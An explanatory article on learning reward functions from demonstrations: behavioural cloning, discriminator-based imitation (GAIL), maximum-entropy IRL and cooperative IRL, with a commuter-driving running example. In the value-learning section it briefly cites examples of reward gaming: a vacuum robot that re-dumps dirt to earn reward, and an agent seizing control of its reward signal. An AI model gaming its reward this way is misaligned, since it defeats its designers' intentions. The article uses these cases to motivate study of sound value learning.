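# Learning reward functions from expert demonstrations with adversarial discriminators, and what this offers value learning

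## Background: demonstrations, rewards, and how a classifier measures a density ratio

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use recordings of an expert to train an agent, without giving it a score for the task. While the agent practises, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's recorded behaviour from the agent's. The agent receives a high reward when the discriminator rates its behaviour as probably the expert's, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Over many rounds, the agent's behaviour should become hard to distinguish from the expert's.

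Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is closely related to imitation learning, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. This function assigns a number to each situation and action, and the expert is assumed to maximise the total. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes the two methods by whether the researcher wants to learn how the expert solves the task (imitation learning) or why the expert behaves that way (IRL).

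People who work on value learning are interested in why an expert acts as they do. They propose that an AI system learn what people want instead of pursuing a fixed objective written by its designers. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about a paper by Nate Soares, gives the motive: a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and the program could fit its makers' intentions badly. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) names IRL among the methods developed for value learning. It therefore matters whether a discriminator trained on data from people recovers only the expert's behaviour in the recorded circumstances or recovers the expert's objective, which a machine could go on pursuing in circumstances that no recording covers.

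### A drive home in the vocabulary of the field

Suppose a driver goes home from work every evening. The *state* is the junction she has reached, plus anything else that affects what happens next, such as the traffic. The *action* is the turn she takes. The *dynamics* give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. For example, the main road usually leads to the bridge, but a closure sometimes sends her round by the station. Her *policy*, written pi(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. If at one junction she takes the main road on 80% of evenings and the back road on 20%, her policy there gives those actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

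A *reward function* r(s,a) assigns a number to each state and action. Hers might subtract a point for every minute on the road and another for every minute in heavy traffic. A *discount factor* gamma, between 0 and 1, gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of gamma^t, so later rewards count for less. With gamma at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards, and reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return.

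The *demonstrations* are a log of the states and actions from her evening trips, in order and without rewards. The turns she took are the only evidence in the log of whether she minds the travel time or the traffic.

One more quantity does most of the work later. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

rho(s,a) = (1 - gamma) × sum over t of gamma^t × P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

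Suppose the driver always reaches the junction at step 3 and never returns to it. With gamma at 0.9, the junction has weight 0.1 × 0.9^3, or about 0.073, of which 0.058 belongs to the main road and 0.015 to the back road. The factor (1 - gamma) makes all the entries add up to one, so rho is a probability distribution. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) omits this factor, which changes only the scale.

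The expected return of a policy is the sum of rho(s,a) × r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, divided by (1 - gamma). The policy affects this formula only through rho, so a learner whose occupancy measure equals the expert's earns the same return as the expert under *every* reward function of states and actions, including the expert's own. A learner can therefore do exactly as well as the driver without knowing what she cares about, as long as the roads stay the same. The occupancy measure also determines the policy in every state the agent visits, because dividing rho(s,a) by the sum of rho over all actions in that state gives pi(a|s).

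### Copying the actions, and why small errors grow

The simplest way to imitate is to treat the log as a set of questions with answers. Here is a state; which action did the expert take? *Behavioural cloning* fits a policy to these pairs by supervised learning, usually by minimising the negative log-likelihood:

loss(pi) = - average over demonstrated pairs (s,a) of log pi(a|s)

At the junction, given enough evenings, the loss is smallest when the policy assigns 80% probability to the main road and 20% to the back road. The method needs no reward, no practice and no further contact with the expert.

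Behavioral cloning is weak because the learner's own actions determine which states it reaches, and the expert's demonstrations may not cover them. For example, the log of an expert driver who never gets lost has no entries for the streets where a lost driver ends up. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) attributes the initial mistakes to networks too small to reproduce the expert's decisions and to demonstrations that leave out part of the task. After a mistake, the learner is in a less familiar state, where it is less accurate and drifts further.

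Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), drawing on earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, quantify the drift in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner errs with probability epsilon in the states that the expert visits, then the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T² × epsilon. This is because the first slip can happen at any of the T steps, with a probability of about epsilon at each, and can spoil up to T steps. With T = 100 and epsilon = 0.001, slips that didn't affect later steps would add 0.1 to the cost, while the bound allows 10. On some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

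Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the learner drive and asks the expert what she would have done in each state the learner reached. The learner then retrains with those answers added to the data, and the process repeats. This reduces the excess cost to about u × T × epsilon, where epsilon is now measured in the states the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In driving, u is small if every wrong turn leaves the car a block from the right road, but if one leads onto a motorway, u can be as large as T and the gain disappears. DAgger also needs an expert who remains available during training, but *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method.

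Foster, Block and Misra (2024) complicate the textbook picture in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They found that behavioural cloning with the log-likelihood loss above does not necessarily need more demonstrations as the task gets longer. This holds if the total reward stays within a fixed range however long the task lasts, and if the family of policies under consideration contains the expert's and is not too complex, which in practice means using one policy for all time steps rather than a new one for each. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall stayed flat or shrank slightly as they lengthened the task. But when rewards arrive at every step and the expert mixes her actions at random, as the driver does, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow quadratically with the length of the task.

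In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed that when actions can take any value in a range, as a steering angle can, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the expert is also smooth and deterministic and the system damps small disturbances by itself. Their proof constructs two systems, each with its own expert, that cannot be reliably told apart from the demonstrations. A policy that copies the demonstrations well destabilises one of them. Demonstrations that spread widely over the possible states avoid the problem, and more elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid it too.

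Compounding error is thus a milder problem for choosing words or chess moves than for motor control, but in both cases a low training error is weak evidence that the policy will succeed. According to *Physical AI* (2026), success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy encounters when it runs.

Ho and Ermon argue that IRL avoids compounding error because a learned cost function ranks whole trajectories rather than fitting single decisions. But the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also covers inverse methods that get no further interaction with the environment. This suggests that the benefit comes from practice, in which the learner acts, sees where it ends up, and receives a signal about those states. Adversarial methods get that signal from a classifier.

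### The optimal classifier

The mathematics comes from work on generating images. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained one network to produce samples and another, the discriminator D, to output the probability that a sample came from the real data. In imitation learning, the expert's state-action pairs take the place of the real data, and the learner's take the place of the generated samples.

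Write x for a state-action pair, p_E(x) for its probability under the expert's occupancy measure and p_L(x) for its probability under the learner's. Take equal numbers of samples from both sides. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, amounts to maximising

V(D) = average over expert samples of log D(x) + average over learner samples of log(1 - D(x))

With plenty of samples, the averages become sums over all x, weighted by the two distributions:

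V(D) = sum over x of [ p_E(x) log D(x) + p_L(x) log(1 - D(x)) ]

If D can take any value at each x, independently of its values elsewhere, each term has its own maximum. Fix one x and call its output y. The derivative of p_E log y + p_L log(1 - y) is p_E/y - p_L/(1 - y), which is zero when p_E × (1 - y) = p_L × y. Solving for y gives

D(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p_L(x))

The expression is concave in y, so this is the maximum. It is also what Bayes' rule gives for the probability that x came from the expert, when half of all samples do. Dividing D by 1 - D cancels the denominator and leaves p_E/p_L, the *density ratio*. In logarithms:

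log D(x) - log(1 - D(x)) = log( p_E(x) / p_L(x) )

Most discriminators compute a raw score, the logit, and then squeeze it into the interval from 0 to 1. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, state that at the optimum the logit equals the log of the density ratio. If the samples are unequal in number, the logit shifts by a constant, which is log 2, or about 0.69, when there are twice as many expert samples.

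The classifier needs only samples from p_E and p_L, which is convenient because the learner cannot write down either density. Both depend on the dynamics, which the learner does not know, and p_E also depends on the expert's unknown policy.

An occupancy measure is the frequency of a state times the probability of the action in that state, so the log ratio is the sum of a state term and an action term. The state term is the log of how much more often the expert visits the state than the learner does, and the action term is the log of how much more often the expert takes the action in that state. Behavioural cloning deals only with the action term. The state term lowers the ratio on a street where the expert never drives, even if the learner drives faultlessly there.

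### One junction, two roads

Shrink the world to the one junction, so that the state part drops out. The expert takes the main road (A) 80% of the time and the back road (B) 20%. A learner that has yet to learn anything takes each half the time. The optimal discriminator outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 for A and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 for B. The log ratios are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) = -0.92. With these as rewards, the learner shifts towards A, and the numbers change as it does:

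| Learner's share of A and B | D for A | D for B | Log ratio for A | Log ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.47 | -0.92 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.13 | -0.41 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.471 | 0.667 | -0.12 | 0.69 |

If the learner overshoots, as in the last row, the signs flip and the back road earns the higher reward. When the learner matches the expert, both outputs are 0.5 and the reward no longer favors either choice.

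The driver's tastes are the same in all four rows, but the numbers change because they measure her behavior *relative to the learner's*. The zeros in the third row mean that the classifier can no longer distinguish her choices from the learner's, even though she still prefers one road and takes it four times as often as the other. If someone saved the discriminator at that point and used it as the reward function for a new learner, that learner would receive a constant reward. The log ratio can therefore be used to train the learner, but inferring what the expert wants from it requires further assumptions.

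### What the derivation takes for granted

The formula holds for full distributions, but a real learner has only a finite log. A driver who takes the main road 80% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of taking it on exactly seven of ten evenings. A classifier fitted perfectly to that log would make 70% the target. The shortage of data is far worse in large environments. Ho and Ermon point out that most state-action pairs never occur in the demonstrations, so a learner that matched the samples exactly could never do anything the expert happened not to do during recording.

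The ratio is also useful only where the expert's and learner's behaviour overlap. Where the learner goes but the expert never does, p_E and D are zero and the log ratio is minus infinity. If the two sets of behaviour have nothing in common, a perfect classifier outputs 1 on every expert sample and 0 on every learner sample. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) explains that, for image generators, the classifier's output is then flat on each side, so its gradient can vanish and leave the generator unable to improve. An imitation learner trains on rewards rather than that gradient, but it has a similar problem because the classifier scores every wrong action as equally wrong.

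The derivation also maximised each term separately, but a neural network cannot change its output at one x without changing it at others. This is a limitation when the network is too small to express the ratio, but it helps when the log is short, because the classifier can apply what it learned on one street to a similar one.

Finally, the derivation assumes that the discriminator is optimal. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training it to completion at every round takes too much computation and overfits a finite dataset. They instead alternated between discriminator and generator updates, with one step of each in their experiments, reasoning that the discriminator stays near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly. In practice, then, the learner's reward is an estimate that lags behind a changing ratio.

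### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Two standard measures say how far apart expert and learner are overall. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from P to Q is the average log ratio over samples from P:

KL(P || Q) = sum over x of P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL(P || Q) is zero only when P and Q are equal. It is infinite if P gives some probability to an x that Q rules out, and swapping P and Q can change its value. At the junction, with the learner at 50%, KL(expert || learner) is 0.193 and KL(learner || expert) is 0.223. The first figure is also the average of the optimal logit over the expert's choices, which is 0.8 × 0.47 - 0.2 × 0.92, up to rounding.

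The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares both distributions with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P || M) + ½ KL(Q || M)

Swapping P and Q no longer changes the result. The result is always finite, because M gives some probability to every outcome that P or Q can produce, and it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. At the junction it is 0.051.

This second measure is the one that the classifier's training objective contains. Goodfellow and colleagues put the optimal D back into V and obtained

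V = -log 4 + 2 × JS(p_E, p_L)

For the driver that is -1.386 + 0.101 = -1.285. A learner that makes the best possible discriminator perform worse therefore reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which reaches zero only when the learner's distribution equals the expert's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this the "clean population story", meaning that it holds for an ideal discriminator and whole distributions, not for small batches and finite networks.

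A designer can also use a different divergence. Chirra and colleagues split adversarial imitation into estimating the density ratio and turning it into a reward, a step they call reward assignment. Switching divergences changes the reward formula but not the ratio.

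## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and the proposal to learn human values this way, 1998 to 2016

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. The reward functions of people and animals can't be observed directly, so a scientist who wants to explain their behaviour as reward maximisation has to infer the rewards from that behaviour. An engineer who wants a machine to learn a skill by watching has to do the same.

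Two years later Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng took the simplest case, an expert who acts perfectly. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) they characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write V(s) for the return the expert can expect from state s onwards. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the standard definition of an optimal policy. In every state,

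average V(next state) after the expert's action ≥ average V(next state) after any other action

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because every V is then zero, both sides are equal, and any choice the driver makes is optimal. Many other rewards pass too. V is a weighted sum of the rewards along the way, so doubling an acceptable reward gives another acceptable one, and so does adding two of them together. Even perfect knowledge of what the expert does therefore leaves many candidates, and choosing between them requires a criterion other than optimality. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the expert beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible tie-breaker, but the expert's real reward may not have this property.

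### Matching features instead of finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to live with the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state:

r(s) = w1 × f1(s) + w2 × f2(s) + ...

For the driver, one feature might count minutes on the road and another might count minutes in heavy traffic, and only she knows the weights. The policy's return is then the same weighted sum, using the expected total of each feature.

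Her trips might average 25 minutes, 5 of them in heavy traffic. If we ignore discounting, a learner whose trips have the same two averages earns the same return as she does, whatever the weights are. If each minute subtracts one point and each minute of heavy traffic subtracts one more, both score -30. If each minute of heavy traffic subtracts three more instead, both score -40. A small mismatch has little effect on the return, since the returns differ by at most epsilon when the weights have total size at most 1 and the learner's feature totals are within epsilon of the expert's.

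The guarantee depends on the list of features. Suppose the driver also avoids a narrow street where children play, and no feature records it. A learner can match her 25 minutes and her 5 minutes exactly while driving down that street every evening. Abbeel and Ng showed that the learner's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss, so the guarantee is weak if they miss what she cares about most. A separate feature for every state-action pair removes the problem, because the feature totals then equal the occupancy measure up to a constant factor, but such a long list needs far more demonstrations.

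Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature totals. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below epsilon, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it runs reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds this policy to the collection and repeats. At the end, the designer either inspects the collection and picks a policy, or lets the learner choose one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that make the average features match the expert's.

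Abbeel and Ng pointed out that the search for weights is a classification problem. If the expert's feature totals are labelled +1 and the learner's -1, a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points by the widest possible gap, finds the weights. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the whole algorithm this way: one component trains a classifier to tell the expert from every strategy tried so far, and another looks for a policy that the classifier classifies as the expert. Adversarial imitation uses the same loop, and Goodfellow and colleagues trained image generators with it ten years after Abbeel and Ng. In Abbeel and Ng's version, however, the classifier receives only feature totals, and the learner solves its task completely in every round.

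Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a simulated car on a motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) to "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible), and the learner's driving qualitatively matched all five. For value learning, the learned reward weights are more interesting than the driving. They look right for the nice driver, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and the largest lane bonus for the right lane. In the fifth style the demonstrator held the middle lane and ignored other cars, and the algorithm gave collisions a small positive weight. A car that never leaves the middle lane hits whatever is in it, so it is hard to tell from the demonstration whether the driver likes collisions or is indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged this. Their guarantee covers the learner's performance, and they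 did not claim that the algorithm finds the true reward.

### The maximum entropy model

Many policies can share the same feature totals. The driver's average of 25 minutes could come from a 25-minute route every evening, or from a coin flip between a 20-minute route and a 30-minute one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that feature matching had no rule for choosing, and they borrowed one from statistics. Of all the distributions over routes that match the expert's features, take the one with the highest entropy, which is to say the most random one. Any other choice builds in a preference between routes that the features don't support. On a road network where every turn leads where it should, the rule gives

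P(route) = exp(reward of the route) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all routes. Equally good routes are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a route's probability by about 2.7. A driver who sometimes takes a worse road no longer contradicts the model.

The formula can mispredict behaviour when it is extended to chance outcomes by multiplying exp(reward) by the probability of the chance events along a route. Gleave and Toyer (2022) illustrate this in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with an example simplified from Brian Ziebart's thesis. A long path always reaches a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth -100. The extended formula treats the successful shortcut as a route the agent could choose, with log 2 subtracted from its total reward. If the agent discounts the future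 steeply enough, the model predicts that it will take the shortcut, although the long path always has the higher expected return.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired this by counting only the randomness in the agent's choices, each one conditioned on what the agent knows when it makes it. With discounting, the *causal entropy* of a policy is

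H(pi) = average over the policy's trajectories of the sum over t of gamma^t × ( -log pi(a_t|s_t) )

In the maximum causal entropy model, the expert maximises expected return plus H. Three equations describe the policy that does so:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + gamma × average of V(next state)

V(s) = log of the sum over actions of exp Q(s,a)

pi(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) - V(s) )

Q is the value of an action, and V is the value of a state before an action is chosen. The log of a sum of exponentials is a soft version of a maximum. If an ordinary maximum replaces it, the first two equations become value iteration, the textbook method for computing an optimal plan. The log-probability of an action equals Q - V, which is called the action's soft advantage. AIRL, a later method, relies heavily on this equality.

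At the junction from the first section, the driver takes the main road 80% of the time. Her odds are four to one, so Q must be higher for the main road by log 4, or 1.39. This rules out the all-zero reward, which predicts an even split. It also rules out a reward that doubles the gap to 2.77, because the model would then predict the main road on 94% of evenings. An optimal planner would behave the same under the original and doubled rewards, but in this model the driver's mistakes are evidence of how strongly she prefers the main road.

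The soft value also includes a bonus for having options. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper gives an example with three equally good routes, where one is separate from the start and the other two share their first stretch before forking. If every route has a reward of zero, the fork has a soft value of log 2, or about 0.69, because two routes continue from it. The driver therefore heads for the fork with probability 2/3 and takes each of the three routes with probability 1/3. A rival model of that period, which scored each action by the best route available after it, would give the separate route 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Whether real drivers choose between whole routes or between turns is an empirical question, and the answer affects which reward a researcher infers from the same driving data.

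Another argument for the principle doesn't depend on how experts make decisions. Ziebart and colleagues proved in the 2010 paper that, among predictors that know only the feature averages and the dynamics, the maximum causal entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case prediction loss. This makes it a cautious forecast of what someone will do next, which is weaker than a true account of what she wants. Researchers still use the principle to choose among rewards, as in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies it to models of very large populations.

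### The likelihood and its gradient

Fitting the model means choosing reward parameters theta under which the demonstrations are as probable as possible. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities, which depend on theta, and transition probabilities, which don't. Taking logs and weighting step t by gamma^t, the part that matters is

L(theta) = average over expert trajectories of the sum over t of gamma^t × log pi_theta(a_t|s_t)

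Each log pi equals Q - V, which is r(s_t,a_t) + gamma × average V(next state) - V(s_t). With enough demonstrations, the average over next states agrees with what happened in the log, so the V that one step adds is the V that the following step subtracts. Everything cancels except the rewards and the first V:

L(theta) = average expert return under r_theta - V_theta(start)

The first term rises when the reward favours what the expert did. The second subtracts V at the start, which measures how well the model's own agent could do under the same reward. Raising the reward of every road by the same amount therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged on a trip of fixed length. The likelihood improves only when the expert's choices gain reward relative to the alternatives.

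Differentiating V at the start gives the model's expected total of the reward's derivatives, so

gradient of L = expert's average of [ sum of gamma^t × gradient of r_theta ] - model's average of the same

When the reward r is linear, its gradient is the feature vector, so the gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's features minus the model's own. This gradient is zero when the two match, so the most likely reward is also one whose policy matches the expert's features. Gleave and Toyer note that r can also be a neural network. The feature-matching argument then no longer applies, though the method still seems to work well in practice.

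At the single junction, theta is the reward for the main road, and the reward for the back road is fixed at zero. When theta is 0, the model takes the main road half the time, and the gradient is the driver's share minus the model's, 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3. When theta is 1, the model's share is 0.73 and the gradient is 0.07. The gradient reaches zero when theta is 1.39. Unlike the log ratio in the first section, theta doesn't become zero when the model matches the driver, so the behavioural model keeps a record of her preference that the bare classifier did not. But adding 5 to the reward of both roads would fit her choices equally well, and longer tasks leave subtler ambiguities of the same kind.

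### Why every step needs a plan

The expert's half of the gradient takes little computation, because the features in the log only need to be added up once. The model's half depends on how an agent with the current theta would behave, which changes at every update. For example, a slightly higher penalty for heavy traffic may change the best turn at a junction miles before the traffic.

Each gradient step has two passes. The backward pass starts from the end of the task and computes Q and V for every state and action, which means solving a complete planning problem. The forward pass follows the resulting policy from the start to find how often it visits each state. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 study of taxi drivers used a map of Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions, and each destination made a slightly different planning problem. To save time, they considered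 only a smaller class of reasonably good routes.

A road map is still an easy case, because the researcher knows where each turn leads. A robot arm has continuously many positions, and its dynamics may be unknown. The researcher then has to run reinforcement learning until it has nearly converged, update the reward by one step, and start again. Gleave and Toyer call this "extremely expensive". Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has the same loop, which ran for 30 rounds in the motorway experiment. Much of the appeal of adversarial methods is that they avoid this loop.

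The taxi study also gives some idea of how useful an inferred reward is. The data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers over 12 weeks. The team described routes by 22 features, such as road type and the number of left turns, learned one set of weights from 20% of the usable trips, and predicted the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72% for a model that always chose the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the real route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. The weights helped predict trips outside the training set, which supports the idea that the model had learned something like a preference. But the improvement over the fastest-route model was modest, and no one could compare the weights with the drivers' real ones.

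In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues could make that comparison because they had written the true cost function for a simulated helicopter themselves. They generated five clumsy demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. A controller optimised for the cost they inferred did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better. Copying the demonstrations would reproduce the noise, which a learner that recovers the aim can leave out. But the demonstrator, an optimal controller with random error, was very close to the expert that the model assumes.

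### The case for learning values this way

The argument for value learning begins with the difficulty of writing down an objective. Abbeel and Ng knew how to drive but doubted that they could state the right trade-off between speed, following distance and lane changes. They remarked that the "true" reward might be the driver's personal happiness, but a learning algorithm can't use that until someone expresses it as a function of the states. Simple objectives can also reward the wrong behaviour. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and whose best policy is to repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up.

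Nate Soares adds in *The Value Learning Problem* that intelligence alone won't make a machine do what its designers meant. The machine could fully understand their intentions and still pursue the objective they wrote. They would have to build it so that what it learns about their intentions determines what it does.

Behaviour then comes in as evidence. The driver can't recite her weights, but every turn she takes depends on them. Economists use the same idea when they infer preferences from what people buy. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) describes an agent built around such evidence. He worried that an agent which maximises a reward signal has a reason to seize control of the signal. His alternative assigns a probability to each candidate utility function and revises the probabilities as evidence arrives. In simplified form, it scores an action by

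sum over candidates U of P(U given the evidence) × expected U if the agent takes the action

IRL is a natural way to supply those probabilities.

Inferring a reward has its clearest advantage over copying in new situations. Suppose the bridge closes for good. A policy copied from the log still sends the car towards the bridge, because that is what the driver did at each junction. A reward that penalises minutes and traffic still applies, and a planner with a new map can use it to find her a good way home. Abbeel and Ng wrote that reinforcement learning is founded on the assumption that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The hope is that human values could guide a powerful machine in the same way, through circumstances that no person has faced.

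The argument is weak because demonstrations provide little evidence about the situations where it most depends on the inferred reward. Gleave and Toyer observe that many rewards consistent with the log differ only in states the expert never visited. While the bridge is open, nothing in the log shows whether the driver dislikes the tunnel. A reward function will still assign the tunnel a value, and the planner will act on it. The argument therefore requires the inferred reward to be correct off the recorded path, which feature matching does not guarantee.

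Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of IRL. In imitation, an incorrect reward does no harm as long as it helps the learner behave like the expert. When the aim is to find out what a person wants, the inferred preferences must match the person's own as closely as possible. Most of the successes described above are in imitation. Value learning must also account for experts who err in ways that the maximum entropy model doesn't describe.

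### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A machine can learn a person's reward function correctly and still use it wrongly. The driver values eating dinner, so a machine that adopted her reward function literally would try to eat dinner itself instead of driving her to hers. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, addressed this by changing the problem that the machine has to solve.

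*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* is a game in which a person and a robot act in the same world and both receive the person's reward. The reward depends on a parameter, theta, that the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot starts with a probability for each possible theta, updates these probabilities as it observes the person, and chooses actions that give a high reward on average across them. Ordinary IRL produces a single estimate of the reward, which a planner then uses. Here the robot learns and acts within the same problem, so it has a reason to ask a question or hold back from a drastic step when learning more about theta could change what it should do. This safeguard fails if the robot gives zero probability to what the person actually cares about, because no observation can then raise that probability.

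The game also changes what the person should do. Standard IRL assumes that the expert pursues her reward as if nobody were learning from her. Suppose the driver loses one point per minute on the road and a further w points per minute in heavy traffic. The car knows only that w lies somewhere between 0 and 2, every value equally likely. She drives tonight, and from tomorrow the car drives, with roadworks changing the times:

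| Road | Tonight: minutes (of which heavy traffic) | From tomorrow: minutes (of which heavy traffic) |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 (4) | 20 (8) |
| River road | 22 (2) | 23 (4) |
| Back road | 24 (0) | 28 (0) |

Suppose her true w is 0.9. Tonight she would lose 23.6 points on the main road, 23.8 on the river road and 24 on the back road. Acting as if alone, she takes the main road. Anyone with w below 1 would do the same, and anyone with w above 1 would take the back road, so the car learns only that w is below 1. Its best guess is 0.5, which implies that the main road will still be best from tomorrow, with a loss of 24 points against 25 for the river road. With her true w, she will lose 27.2 points on the main road and 26.6 on the river road. Because she demonstrated by choosing the best road for tonight alone, she will lose an extra 0.6 points every evening from tomorrow.

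If she and the car both know that tonight is a lesson, she can take the river road. Someone driving only for herself would have no reason to prefer that road, so the two can treat it as the sign for "somewhere in the middle", and the car takes it from then on. She loses 0.2 points once, on the night of the lesson, and recovers them by the next evening. Because the game still allows her to drive as if alone, the best joint plan can never be worse than ordinary demonstration followed by the car's best response.

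The gain depends on the driver and the car treating the same trips as lessons. If a driver with w at 0.2 takes the river road tonight to post a letter, and the car treats the trip as a lesson, it will take the river road from tomorrow and she will lose 23.8 points an evening, compared with 21.6 on the main road.

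## Matching the expert's behaviour with a discriminator: GAIL, 2016

Many people who collect demonstrations only want a machine that can do the task. Ho and Ermon, who introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), observed that researchers often judged IRL algorithms by how well an agent performed after training on the inferred reward. They asked why an algorithm should infer a reward at all if the aim is performance, since the inference takes a lot of computation and the learner must still work out how to act on the result.

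"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" works out which policy a learner ends up with if it runs IRL and then trains on the recovered reward function. It then looks for a way to reach the same policy with less computation.

### What IRL followed by reinforcement learning computes

Ho and Ermon start from the maximum causal entropy model but let the reward be any function of state and action, without a list of features to limit it. With this much freedom, the demonstrations settle very little. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that trajectories the expert never took can have almost any reward, as long as they earn less than hers. Ho and Ermon therefore add a *regulariser*, psi(r), a penalty that is large for reward functions the designer wants to discourage. IRL then chooses the r that maximises

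expert's return under r - (highest return plus entropy that any policy achieves under r) - psi(r)

The GAIL paper uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and its discriminator outputs the probability that a sample came from the learner. The formulas here instead use rewards and the probability that a sample came from the expert, as Song and colleagues do when they restate the theory.

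The argument replaces policies with occupancy measures. Every policy has an occupancy measure, and the converse also holds. Take any table of non-negative numbers rho(s,a) that satisfies, in every state s,

sum over a of rho(s,a) = (1 - gamma) × P(start in s) + gamma × sum over s', a' of P(s | s', a') × rho(s', a')

The equation balances visits to s against the two ways of getting there, starting in s or arriving from another pair. Any table that satisfies it is the occupancy measure of exactly one policy, ignoring what the policy would do in states it never reaches. Searching over these tables is therefore equivalent to searching over policies, but easier. The driver's return is a complicated function of her policy, because changing her turn at one junction affects how often she reaches every later junction, but it is just a weighted sum of the entries in rho. The entropy H is strictly concave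 in rho, so the whole problem has a single best solution.

The main result is that IRL followed by reinforcement learning gives the policy that minimises

psi*(rho_pi - rho_E) - H(pi)

where rho_pi and rho_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, and psi* is the *convex conjugate* of psi:

psi*(rho_pi - rho_E) = maximum over r of [ sum over s, a of (rho_E(s,a) - rho_pi(s,a)) × r(s,a) - psi(r) ]

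The sum is how much more reward the expert earns than the learner when r is the reward function. The maximum is over reward functions, and it selects the one that makes this difference, minus the penalty, as large as possible. So psi* measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the expert's, and the choice of psi determines how that distance is measured.

The proof uses a minimax theorem to swap the order of two choices. IRL chooses the reward first and then the best policy for it, while the formula above chooses the policy first and then the least favourable reward for it. Because the objective is convex in rho and concave in r, the order makes no difference, and both problems have the same saddle point. IRL finds the reward at that point, and reinforcement learning finds the policy. A method that searches for the policy directly can therefore skip IRL and find the same policy.

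### The reward as the price of a constraint

Suppose psi is constant, so that no reward function is discouraged. If the learner's occupancy measure differs from the expert's anywhere, a large enough reward can then make the expert's lead as big as anyone likes. The only way to keep psi* finite is to match the expert exactly, and the problem becomes

maximise H(pi), subject to rho_pi(s,a) = rho_E(s,a) for every s and a

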